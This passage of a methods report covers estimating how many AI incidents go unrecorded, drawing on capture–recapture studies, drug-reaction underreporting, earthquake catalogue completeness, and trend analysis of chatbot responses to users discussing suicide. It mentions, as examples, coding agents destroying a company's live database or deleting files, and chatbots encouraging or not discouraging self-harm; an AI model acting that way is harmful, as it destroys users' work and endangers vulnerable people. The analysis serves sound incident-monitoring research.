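Two of the original analysts replied that choosing those nine regions biases the result. Lists overlap most where few deaths are unrecorded, so the regions with enough overlap probably have the fewest unrecorded deaths. They also matched the commission's data with a list from a government ministry, which raised the number of documented Shining Path killings to 17,687. Rendon answered that the nine regions contain 44% of the observed deaths, that the merged data are provisional, and that 17,687 is much closer to his estimate than to the commission's 31,331.

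That closeness is weak support for Rendon's estimate because 17,687 counts only documented deaths. If his estimate were right, the lists would include 96% of all Shining Path killings, which seems unlikely for a war fought largely in remote areas. His criticism of the subtraction is stronger, since the difference between two uncertain estimates is affected by the errors in both. Missed matches between lists would also make the merged count too high, because the same death would be counted more than once.

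Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, including both analysts who replied to Rendon, later repeated the estimate with the ministry's list and a latent class model. This time they could estimate Shining Path killings directly. The seven lists documented 34,962 deaths.

| Estimate | Total deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commission (2003) | 69,280 | |
| Rendon | About 48,000 | |
| Re-analysis, conservative version | 58,234 | 56,741–61,289 |
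| Re-analysis, more liberal version | 65,958 | 61,462–75,387 |

The re-analysis again found that the Shining Path killed more people than the state did. Its two intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same researchers and the same data. Each interval measures how much an estimate could vary by chance under one model, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right.

### Checking a record against a fuller one

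Researchers can avoid these models when they have a nearly complete record. They count how many of its cases also reached the ordinary reporting system. In drug safety, the fuller record usually comes from a hospital or general practice where staff look systematically for side effects.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, doctors and others had failed to report 94% of the reactions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

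That range may look narrow, but it makes a large difference to the implied total.

| Share unreported | True reactions per report | Total implied by 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5.6 | 560 |
| 94% | 17 | 1,700 |
| 98% | 50 | 5,000 |

Half of the studies fall outside even this range. Severity explains only part of the variation. In five general practice studies, 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median share of serious reactions that went unreported was still 95%.

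*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two reporting rates that are further apart. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches, reached the national reporting programme over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. For 27 reports, dividing by the Australian rate gives an estimate of about 38 cases, while dividing by the Canadian rate gives 675.

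Road crashes also go unreported. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damaged property in 2019, and about 32% of crashes that injured someone, were not reported to the police. Such estimates draw partly on surveys that ask drivers about their crashes. Underreporting affects comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers, because companies must report many minor crashes of self-driving cars to the regulator, whereas crash rates for human drivers usually come from police records. Researchers at Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, have therefore adjusted the human rate upwards.

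The correction divides the reported rate by the share that gets reported:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate}}{1 - \text{share unreported}}$$

Suppose police records show 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a company that reports all of its cars' injury crashes has a rate of 2.5, so the cars look more dangerous. Adjusting for an estimated 32% of human crashes going unreported raises the human rate to 2.9, and the cars look safer. If the true share were 15%, the human rate would be 2.4 and the cars would look slightly more dangerous. The comparison can therefore depend on the estimated share of unreported human crashes, which comes from a survey unrelated to the cars.

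### Why these rates do not apply to AI incidents

Each of these figures describes the reporting system in which it was measured, and nothing suggests that a news-based database misses the same share of incidents as a drug regulator. The AI Incident Database held 1,597 incidents in late July 2026. If it had missed 94% of all incidents, the true total would be about 27,000, but there is no evidence that the 94% figure applies to it.

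Doctors who see a severe rash after a new prescription know that drugs can cause it and have a form for reporting it. After a crash, a driver has a damaged car and perhaps an insurer who wants a police report. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may have no sign of the error and no form for reporting it.

A single borrowed rate would also be wrong for both a fatal self-driving taxi crash and a deleted file, because their chances of being recorded are so different. Even a correct average would change whenever one kind of incident became more common. Allmendinger and colleagues add that news-based databases overrepresent large companies, so a correction that fits Alphabet might not fit a small firm.

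### What an estimate for AI incidents would need

The closest model for estimating unrecorded AI incidents may be a study of migrant deaths at sea, *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026). It uses records for 2014 to 2025 from the Missing Migrants Project. The project, run by the UN's migration agency, collects reports of migrants who die or disappear on their journeys. The study sorts the sources for each incident into four categories: international organisations, governments, charities and other civil society groups, and the media. It then treats each category as a separate list.

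The project had recorded 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths. Zens and Sigman estimate that there were actually 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. If so, the project recorded 53% to 72% of the incidents and 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share of deaths is higher because small incidents were the most likely to go unrecorded. Their model allows the lists to depend on each other, which is necessary because journalists often use government press releases.

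All four lists pass through one team, which weakens this approach. Once staff had confirmed an incident from a UN report, they may not always have noted that a newspaper covered it too. Missing source labels would make the overlap look too small and the estimate too high.

An analyst could try the same approach on the AI Incident Database, which attaches several reports to many incidents, by sorting the reports into news, court documents, academic papers and social media posts. Contributors mostly submit news articles, so the other three lists would probably be short, and the analyst would still learn little about incidents that never became public.

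A better estimate would include lists that don't depend on the press. Several exist or are in preparation, but each has drawbacks.

| Possible list | Why it would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings and regulators' decisions | Officials record cases that journalists ignore | They arrive late, and coverage may prompt a case |
| Insurance claims | Businesses claim for losses they never publicise | Only insured losses appear |
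| Confidential reports from health workers | They can include harms that only staff noticed | Privacy rules may prevent matching |
| Public posts on X | Users describe failures too small for the news | Most authors are software developers |
| Developers' logs | They contain events that no user reported | Each company sees only its own products |

The OECD has planned to supplement its news monitor with court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and open submissions. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents from public information and their customers' private data. Either plan could supply a list for capture–recapture, although neither is intended for that purpose.

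The lists would also need enough detail for their entries to be matched. Each entry should give at least the date of the event, the product and version, the organisation or place, the type of harm and a short account of what happened. Existing collections are harder to match than they need to be. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, even the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which collect similar material, use different data structures. In Peru, matching the commission's records took an 18-person team with help from computers.

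Confidentiality makes matching even harder, because systems like NASA's remove identifying details that would often show whether two reports describe the same event. A trusted organisation could match the full reports first, then release only the number of incidents that appear in each combination of lists. These counts are enough for capture–recapture, unless the analyst also wants separate estimates by severity or product.

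A first estimate would be more credible if it covered one narrow kind of event, such as cases in 2026 where a coding agent destroyed a US company's live database. The victims would usually notice, and reports could plausibly reach an insurer, a developer's support desk or X. Lists of cases from these three sources might give a usable estimate of how many cases were missing from all three.

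## What do earthquake catalogues teach about missing small events?

Capture–recapture needs at least two lists, but seismologists can estimate how many small earthquakes are missing from a single catalogue. They can do this because earthquakes follow a regular law in which they become about ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude. Nobody has established such a law for AI incidents, so the calculation does not apply to them, though several of the precautions that seismologists take with incomplete records still apply.

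### How one catalogue can reveal its own gaps

Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published the law in 1944:

$$\log_{10} N(\ge M) = a - bM$$

Here $N(\ge M)$ is the number of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more in a given region and period. The constant $a$ depends on how active the region is. The slope $b$, usually close to 1, determines how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one extra unit means ten times as much ground movement.

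The magnitude of completeness, $M_c$, is the size above which a catalogue contains practically every earthquake. Counts follow the Gutenberg–Richter law above $M_c$ but fall short of it below, and the shortfall is an estimate of how many earthquakes the network missed.

Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more and is complete above that size. If $b$ is 1, the law predicts 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more. If the catalogue contains only 4,000, about 6,000 are missing, all between magnitudes 2 and 3.

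The estimated number of missing earthquakes depends heavily on the slope $b$. With a slope of 0.9, the law predicts about 7,900 earthquakes, 3,900 more than the catalogue contains. With a slope of 1.1, it predicts 12,600, or 8,600 more than the catalogue contains. The two predictions differ more at lower magnitudes, reaching about 63,000 and 158,000 earthquakes at magnitude 1.

### Estimating the slope

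In 1965, Keiiti Aki published the standard formula for the slope:

$$b = \frac{0.434}{\text{mean magnitude} - \text{threshold}}$$

The analyst chooses a magnitude threshold and averages the magnitudes of all earthquakes at or above it. If $b$ is 1, this mean is 0.434 above the threshold. If small earthquakes make up a larger share, the mean is closer to the threshold and $b$ is higher.

The formula assumes that the catalogue is complete above the threshold. If small earthquakes are missing, the mean is too high, which makes the estimated slope too low. The next table splits the invented catalogue into size classes.

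| Magnitude | True number | In the catalogue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5 | 6,838 | 1,400 | 20% |
| 2.5–3.0 | 2,162 | 1,600 | 74% |
| 3.0–3.5 | 684 | 684 | 100% |
| 3.5 and over | 316 | 316 | 100% |

The true slope is 1. Aki's formula gives a different answer for each threshold that is too low:

| Threshold | Earthquakes used | Mean magnitude | Estimated $b$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
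| 2.0 | 4,000 | 2.71 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 2,600 | 2.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3.0 | 1,000 | 3.43 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 3.5 | 316 | 3.93 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The standard error, roughly $b/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ earthquakes, measures only chance variation. It is smallest for the worst estimate, because the lowest threshold includes the most data. An analyst who trusted the slope of 0.61 would expect about 59 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in this catalogue, while the true law gives 10.

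Real catalogues show the same pattern. In *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?*, Prabowo and Petrillo (2026) applied Aki's formula to 16,749 earthquakes in the aftershock sequence of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. The estimated slope was 0.39 with a magnitude threshold of 1.0, 0.59 with 1.5 and 0.86 with 2.0. Methods designed for incomplete catalogues put the slope slightly above 1, yet the standard error of the 0.39 estimate was only 0.002.

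### Finding the completeness threshold

The quickest method, maximum curvature, picks the size class with the most recorded earthquakes. In the invented catalogue that is 2.5–3.0, so the method would put the threshold at 2.5. But the catalogue is missing a quarter of the earthquakes in that class. Smaller earthquakes are more common, but the network misses more of them. The recorded count peaks where these two effects balance, which is below the true threshold.

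The b-value stability method calculates the slope at successively higher thresholds. The slope rises until the threshold is high enough for the catalogue to be complete, then levels off. At very high thresholds it fluctuates because few earthquakes are left. In the invented catalogue, it levels off at a threshold of 3.0. In a 2005 version, Jochen Woessner and Stefan Wiemer compare the slope at each threshold with its average over the next half unit of magnitude. They accept the first threshold at which the difference is no larger than the slope's uncertainty.

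Other methods model detection as gradual instead of assuming a sharp threshold. One assumes that the chance of detection rises with magnitude along a cumulative normal curve with midpoint $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is 2.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the network detects 16% of earthquakes of magnitude 2.2, half of those of magnitude 2.5, 84% at 2.8 and 98% at 3.1. Such a method uses the whole catalogue, including the incomplete part, but needs enough small earthquakes to fit the curve.

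In *Estimating Magnitude Completeness in Earthquake Catalogs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods, including two of their own, for estimating the magnitude above which a catalogue is complete. They used simulated catalogues of 1,000 to 1 million earthquakes and removed small earthquakes in a controlled way, so they knew the true threshold. Woessner and Wiemer's stability method performed best and was accurate once a catalogue had about 300 earthquakes above the threshold. Maximum curvature began to go wrong when the true threshold exceeded about 2.0, and the eight other methods were all unreliable from 3.5 upwards. Nearly all the errors made catalogues look more complete than they were.

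A harder test combined areas whose completeness thresholds ranged from magnitude 1 to 5, with an average of 3. Seven methods gave estimates between about 1 and 2, and estimates from one of the new methods fluctuated between 0.5 and 2.5. Only the stability method came close to 3, and only for large catalogues divided into at least eight areas. Even 3 would not be a safe threshold for the whole catalogue, because half of the areas were still incomplete at that magnitude.

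These tests show only how the methods perform when the Gutenberg–Richter law holds, because the simulations assume it. Assuming this law is mild in seismology. Wang and colleagues consider checking completeness essential because incomplete catalogues explained many, perhaps most, of the new patterns that researchers claimed to have found in earthquake forecasting.

### Why small aftershocks vanish after a large shock

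Completeness also changes from minute to minute. The ground keeps shaking for some time after a large earthquake, which hides the signals of small aftershocks. The completeness threshold therefore jumps when the earthquake strikes and then falls as the shaking fades.

In their simulations, Prabowo and Petrillo model this with a formula. At $t$ seconds after an earthquake of magnitude $m$, the network detects only earthquakes of at least magnitude

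$$m - 1.4\,\log_{10} t + 0.9$$

For a main shock of magnitude 7.2, this gives:

| Time after the main shock | Smallest detectable earthquake |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.6 |
| 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| 1 hour | 3.1 |
| 1 day | 1.2 |

Large aftershocks raise the detection threshold again. In one simulated sequence, 9,197 of 18,144 earthquakes were missing from the catalogue, mostly small ones soon after the main shock. The catalogue is therefore least complete for small earthquakes when they are most frequent.

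Missing aftershocks lower the estimated slope, $b$, even if nothing about the fault has changed. This can produce false discoveries, because some seismologists interpret a change in $b$ as a sign that the stress on a fault has changed, which might help them judge whether another large earthquake is likely.

Analysts could set the threshold high enough for the worst minutes, but that would discard most of the catalogue. In the simulations, Aki's formula underestimated the slope by 12% with a threshold of 1.0 and still by 10% with a threshold of 2.0.

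### Using only increases in magnitude

In 2021, Nicholas van der Elst proposed a way around the problem, called b-positive, which uses only the increases in magnitude between successive earthquakes. *Improve the estimate of the b-value in regional catalogs* (Lippiello, Godano and Petrillo, 2025) explains the reasoning. If a network has just detected an earthquake of magnitude 2.1, it will probably also detect a larger one that follows, so the increases are nearly complete even when the catalogue is not. If magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law and are independent, the increases follow an exponential curve with the same slope.

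Suppose the catalogue lists magnitudes 2.1, 2.6, 1.9, 2.0, 3.1, 2.4 and 2.5 in that order. The increases are 0.5, 0.1, 1.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.45. Applied to increases, Aki's formula becomes

$$b = \frac{0.434}{\text{mean increase} - \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest increase that the analyst counts. With $\delta = 0$, the slope is $0.434/0.45 \approx 0.96$. Four increases are far too few for a real estimate, since the standard error would be about 0.5. Analysts normally set $\delta$ above zero, so that the second earthquake is clearly larger than one the network has just shown it can detect.

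The reasoning fails if the second earthquake happens somewhere with fewer seismometers. Lippiello and colleagues tested this with simulated catalogues of 5 to 10 million earthquakes and a true slope of 1.2. They removed 70–80% of the earthquakes to imitate masking by earlier shocks, then removed more to imitate gaps between stations. Plain b-positive still underestimated the slope unless $\delta$ was so large that only about 100 pairs remained. Aki's formula also underestimated it with each of three ways of choosing the threshold, including b-value stability. Finding a single threshold accurately doesn't help much when the threshold varies from place to place and hour to hour.

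A variant called b-more-positive was accurate in this test. For each earthquake, it searches forward for the next larger one nearby, even if smaller ones occur in between. This keeps the two earthquakes within an area of similar station coverage and also yields more pairs.

Prabowo and Petrillo (2026) compared two such variants with a program that adds artificial earthquakes to a catalogue where real ones seem to be missing. In 500 simulated aftershock sequences, both variants came within 1% of the true slope on average. Filling the gaps reduced the error of Aki's formula from 10–12% to 1–2%.

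On three real Californian sequences, however, the b-more-positive estimate fell by more than a tenth after the program added its artificial earthquakes. The other variant, b-more-incomplete, changed by about 3% at most. It first deletes every earthquake that follows a larger one within 200 seconds, which makes the record less complete but more uniform. Nobody knows the true slopes of these sequences, so this result shows that b-more-incomplete is more stable, but not that it is correct.

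Giuseppe Petrillo helped develop both variants and co-wrote both tests, so independent tests would be valuable. The methods also recover only the slope, so an analyst still needs a reliable count above some threshold to estimate the number of missing earthquakes.

### Recovering small events from raw recordings

Seismometers record continuously, whether or not anyone recognises an earthquake in the signal. Researchers can therefore search the recordings years later and find earthquakes that the original catalogue missed.

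Template matching uses known earthquakes to find similar ones. A program slides the waveform of a known earthquake along the continuous recording and calculates how closely the two match at each moment. Two earthquakes in almost the same place produce similar waveforms, so a sudden close match points to another earthquake there, even if it was too weak for an analyst to notice.

*Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California* (Ross, Trugman and colleagues, 2019) used nearly 284,000 known earthquakes as templates to search ten years of recordings.

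| Southern California, 2008–2017 | Original catalogue | After template matching |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Nearly 180,000 | 1.81 million |
| Nearly complete above magnitude | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Average time between earthquakes | 1,753 seconds | 174 seconds |

The additional earthquakes changed what seismologists could conclude. In the original catalogue, a swarm near Brawley in 2012 seemed to begin abruptly, apart from three earthquakes ten hours earlier that looked unrelated. The new catalogue contains 36 earthquakes in those ten hours and shows a gradual start. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 2010, the original catalogue showed increased activity up to about 175 km away, while the new one showed it up to 275 km away.

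A template finds only earthquakes within about 100 to 200 metres of a known one, so the method cannot detect earthquakes where none has been recorded before. Ross and colleagues think this limit caused them to miss very few small earthquakes, because their templates came from 17 years of data. The search can also miss one of two earthquakes that happen at almost the same time in slightly different places.

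The number of earthquakes the search finds also depends on how close a match it requires. *The QTM Seismicity Catalog*, the download page from the region's earthquake data centre (SCEDC), gives the cutoff for the fullest version as 9.5 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a signal normally fluctuates. A lower cutoff would find more real earthquakes but produce more false alarms. SCEDC offers a second version, so users can choose the one that suits their purpose.

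Machine learning can detect earthquakes in places where none has been recorded before. Researchers train a neural network on labelled seismograms to recognise when the two main kinds of wave, P and S, arrive at a station. Another program then works out which arrivals at different stations belong to the same earthquake.

*Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) compares a machine-learning catalogue with a routine one for the earthquakes in central Italy in 2016 and 2017. The routine catalogue has 82,356 earthquakes and the machine-learning one has 900,050. To compare them fairly, the study used the same stations for both and mapped the threshold at which the network almost certainly detects an earthquake.

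| P waves | Routine catalogue | Machine-learning catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness threshold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Range across the region | 1.3–2.2 | 0.2–1.4 |
| Spread between stations (standard deviation) | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The last row refers to the magnitude at which a station detects half of all earthquakes 50 km away. The threshold fell everywhere on the map, but the stations now differed more from one another, perhaps because of local noise or ground conditions unlike those in the training data. An earlier study gave the machine-learning catalogue a single threshold of 0.2. Anyone relying on that figure at the edges of the network could mistake an area with missing earthquakes for a quiet one. Part of the difference between that figure and the new study's results comes from the new study's strict definition, which requires eight stations to detect an earthquake with near certainty.

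Researchers can also add sensors for a short time. In *Detecting Urban Earthquakes with the San Fernando Valley Nodal Array*, Omojola and Persaud (2025) used 140 temporary sensors in a part of Los Angeles with four permanent ones. They located 62 earthquakes in one month, including 36 that the regional network had missed. One cluster revealed a previously unknown fault zone under the valley.

### Does the analogy hold for AI incidents?

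Every method so far relies on a magnitude scale. Seismologists calculate magnitude from measured ground motion, but AI harms have no common unit. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so one incident can have 30 ratings. The paper describes severity information in incident collections as often noisy or unavailable.

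The ratings are also ordered categories without measured distances between them, so a slope cannot be calculated from them. Imagine a database with 90 minor, 9 moderate and 1 severe incident, so that 100 are at least minor, 10 are at least moderate and 1 is severe. If the categories are one unit of magnitude apart, $b$ is 1, and if they are two units apart, $b$ is 0.5. Extending the count to one unit below "minor", the law would predict 1,000 incidents in the first case and about 316 in the second, and the data cannot show which spacing is right.

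A scale for a single kind of harm is easier to imagine. For coding agents, magnitude could be the base-10 logarithm of the number of files deleted, so that one file scores 0 and 10,000 files score 4. But losing one file that contains a thesis can do more harm than losing 10,000 temporary files. Money lost would be a better measure where records include it.

Even with an agreed scale, AI harms might not follow a simple size law. A literature search found no study that had fitted one to harm from real AI incidents. The closest attempt, *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), used test answers instead. It had language models grade 21 other models' answers to 10,000 questions, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. An exponential curve, which is the form the Gutenberg–Richter law takes on a magnitude scale, fitted best for only 4 of the 21 models, and a pure power law fitted best for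 none.

The study's results also depend strongly on Wang's choice of severity scale and threshold. When Wang reduced the nine severity levels to five, the ranking of models by slope almost disappeared. Among models without specialised submodules, larger ones had lower slopes if each model had its own threshold, but higher slopes if all had the same low threshold. The language models that graded the answers agreed only moderately, and an attempt to predict the number of severe errors from milder ones mostly failed. Most incident databases have coarser severity ratings than this test did, so a slope fitted to them would probably be even less reliable.

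*RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 real incidents, an average of 4.9 reports each. Most incidents have few reports and a handful have very many, and the upper end of the distribution approximately follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. This distribution reflects how journalists divide their attention among incidents. A harmless but entertaining failure can attract hundreds of reports, so the number of reports cannot be used to measure the severity of the harm.

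There may be too little data on severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated incidents with self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2025 and classified 96% as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial". With three events above a threshold, the standard error of a slope is more than half the slope. The study calls for a validated severity scale and suggests the scales already used for traffic injuries.

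AI systems also change much faster than faults do. The slope for earthquakes is close to 1 in many regions and decades, so a seismologist can use the slope from one period for the next. But if a developer makes its coding agent ask for confirmation before it deletes more than 100 files, only large deletions become rarer. The slope changes immediately, and last year's slope would predict too many large deletions.

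The most serious problem is that larger AI harms are not always easier to notice. A strong earthquake reaches more seismometers than a weak one, so above some size the network misses almost none. But a chatbot's silly answer can be widely reported while a credit-scoring model that wrongly rejects thousands of people goes unnoticed. For such harms, there may be no size above which the record is complete.

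An error in the count of serious harms then carries through to the whole estimate. Suppose a database contained only 30% of serious harms, and harms followed the law with a slope of 1. An analyst who assumed the record of serious harms was complete would also estimate only 30% of the true number of minor harms.

B-positive fails for the same reason. It works only if detecting one event implies that a larger one soon afterwards would also be detected. But a database that records an amusing translation error on Monday could still miss a biased hiring system on Tuesday. And while a large earthquake hides the small ones that follow, publicity about a famous AI failure may prompt users to report small ones they would otherwise have ignored.

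### What carries over

Incident databases could publish a completeness threshold for each type of event and each period. Maintainers might state that their database contains practically every death in a US robotaxi crash since a certain year, but make no such claim about wrongly rejected job applicants, however severe the harm. They would need an independent record to support the claim about deaths, because they have no law relating the number of incidents to their size that they could use to check it. The period matters because incidents are often added late, so the most recent year is usually the least complete.

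Publishing the threshold above which a record is complete makes fair comparisons between periods possible. *Detecting millions of earthquakes in southern California with template matching* (Ross, Hauksson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the region's threshold fell from about magnitude 2.5 to 1.5 in twenty years. With a slope of 1, this alone would give a tenfold increase in the number of earthquakes above the threshold, so seismologists compare the two periods only above 2.5. Similarly, suppose that a record of deletions by coding agents was complete above 10,000 files in one year and above 100 files in the next. If the total rose from 30 to 200 but deletions of at least 10,000 files rose only from 12 to 14, the fair comparison is 12 to 14, because the record is complete at that size in both years.

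Keeping raw data is as important for AI as for earthquakes. The 1.6 million additional earthquakes in southern California were found in recordings kept for up to a decade. Developers can likewise search stored conversations for close matches to a known failure, or run a better detector over them later. Like template matching, a search for close matches would miss failures unlike any known one.

The most useful idea to borrow may be an explicit model of detection. The central Italy study estimates each station's chance $p$ of detecting an earthquake from its magnitude $M$ and its distance $L$. In a simplified form, the model is

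$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta M + \gamma L)}}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers fitted separately for each station. For AI incidents, $M$ could be the logarithm of the number of files deleted, and other terms could represent the language, the country and how well known the product is. With invented values of $\alpha = -6$ and $\beta = 1.5$ and no other terms, a database would record 0.25% of single-file deletions, 4.7% of deletions of 100 files and 50% of deletions of 10,000 files. Each recorded deletion of 100 files would then represent about 21 real ones.

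Seismologists can fit this model because other stations record earthquakes that a particular station missed. For AI, a developer's logs or an insurer's claims could similarly reveal incidents missing from another source. As in capture–recapture, the records would need to be matched across sources, and the sources would need to be independent.

A temporary study could supply some of the missing data, as the extra sensors did in the San Fernando Valley. For one month, hospital staff could compare every note from the hospital's AI scribe with a recording of the appointment, then count how many errors at each severity level had also reached the ordinary reporting system. That would give the hospital's detection rate for each level.

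## Is harm rising, or only the reporting of it?

Records of AI incidents can increase because people use AI more, because each use is more likely to cause harm, or because people report a larger share of the harm. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate these explanations with public data. The best-documented cases suggest that harm per use has fallen for self-driving cars and for chatbots in conversations about suicide, although total harm grew in both. For deepfakes, hiring software and cyberattacks, nobody knows how many opportunities for harm there are, so we can't tell whether these uses are becoming more dangerous.

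### From a worry to a question with an answer

Mengesha and colleagues start with a "monitoring question" that has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For coding agents, one could ask how many US programmers who let an agent edit their files lost a file for good in 2025. Every part affects the answer. "For good" leaves out programmers who restored the file from a backup, and counting programmers instead of files gives someone who lost ten files the same weight as someone who lost one.

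The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in each of two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

1. Direct measurement: an authoritative source, such as legally required crash reports, gives the number.
2. Proxies: the analyst combines partial sources, for example a census and a survey of how many people receive scam calls.
3. Expert judgement: specialists give a plausible range.
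4. Abstention: the analyst gives no estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Incident databases normally supply only a minimum.

Exposure and the harm rate can each rise or fall, which gives four outcomes:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
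| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

A fifth outcome, "unclassifiable", applies when either trend is too uncertain or too flat to count as rising or falling. "Mitigating" sounds more reassuring than it should. Total harm can still grow if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls, and the label does not show that a safeguard caused the fall.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

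All four estimates could be wrong, so a single calculation might put a case in the wrong category. The analyst therefore gives each estimate an uncertainty factor $u$. If the estimate is 4 million and $u$ is 2, the true value should lie between 2 million and 8 million with 95% probability. This describes a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that are always positive and that an analyst may get wrong by a multiple. A simulated value is

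$$X = \bar X\, e^{\sigma Z}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln u}{1.96}$$

where $\bar X$ is the estimate and $Z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of draws. The simulation then works as follows:

1. The computer draws a value for harm and for exposure in each period.
2. It calculates how exposure and the harm rate changed.
3. It assigns the draw to one of the four trajectories, or to "unclassifiable" if either change is smaller than about 5%.
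4. It repeats this many times and counts the outcomes.
5. It moves weight to "unclassifiable" if the draws disagree about the direction of a trend.

The last step matters when the evidence is weak. If exposure rose in 51% of draws and fell in 49%, almost every draw would fit some trajectory, but together the draws would not show whether exposure was rising or falling. This step would then move nearly all the weight to "unclassifiable".

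### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. As before, a conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source measures this directly, so they built the estimates from proxies:

1. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, its US share and its share of web traffic to estimate weekly US users of all chatbots. The total grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
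2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation in any week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests of successive models. This share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
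| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper gives the last ratio as 3/1.7 when it should be 1.7/3, although its text correctly describes a fall. The harm rate dropped to a little over half its former level while total harm rose by two-thirds.

The database matches contribute almost nothing to this result. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure requires at least three matches in each period to report a trend from a database, and 2024 had only two.

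With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave these weights:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mitigating | 58.6% |
| Unclassifiable | 31.6% |
| Escalating | 9.8% |

According to the published formulas, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. The fifth step subtracts 14 from 82 and counts only the remaining 68% towards a trajectory, which makes the method deliberately cautious.

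The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, even though undesired conversations are by definition a subset of relevant ones. In about one draw in ten, 2024 has more undesired than relevant conversations, which is impossible, so the weights are a rough guide at best.

Annual totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change. Under their assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number therefore ended 2025 close to its January 2024 level, even though total harm supposedly grew by two-thirds that year.

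### Do one company's figures hold for every chatbot?

The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's figures apply to all chatbots. It became more important over the two years because OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60%. The next table tests the assumption by using a share of 80% for 2024 and 60% for 2025. ChatGPT's own harm rate falls from 60% to 33% in every row.

| Assumption about other chatbots | Overall rate, 2024 | Overall rate, 2025 | Ratio |
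|---|---|---|---|
| They improved as much as ChatGPT | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| They stayed at 60% | 60% | 44% | 0.73 |
| They stayed at 60%, and their users had five times as many relevant conversations | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| They worsened from 20% to 80% | 52% | 52% | 1.00 |

The overall rate falls unless other chatbots became much worse, so we can be fairly confident that it fell, but not about how much. The third row may be realistic for companion apps, which let users talk to invented characters and tend to agree with them. Character.AI, the largest, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Such apps are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicides. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking a separate question about teenagers or companion apps.

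A harder problem is whether the figures are right even for ChatGPT. The number of users and the 0.15% appear in both harm and exposure, so they largely cancel when one is divided by the other. What remains is OpenAI's share of undesired responses, and the whole fall in the harm rate comes from that one series. It has several weaknesses:

- OpenAI measured it on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.
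- It published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes.
- It gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o, which many people used in early 2024.
- Models can behave worse in very long conversations, and some users choose an older model.

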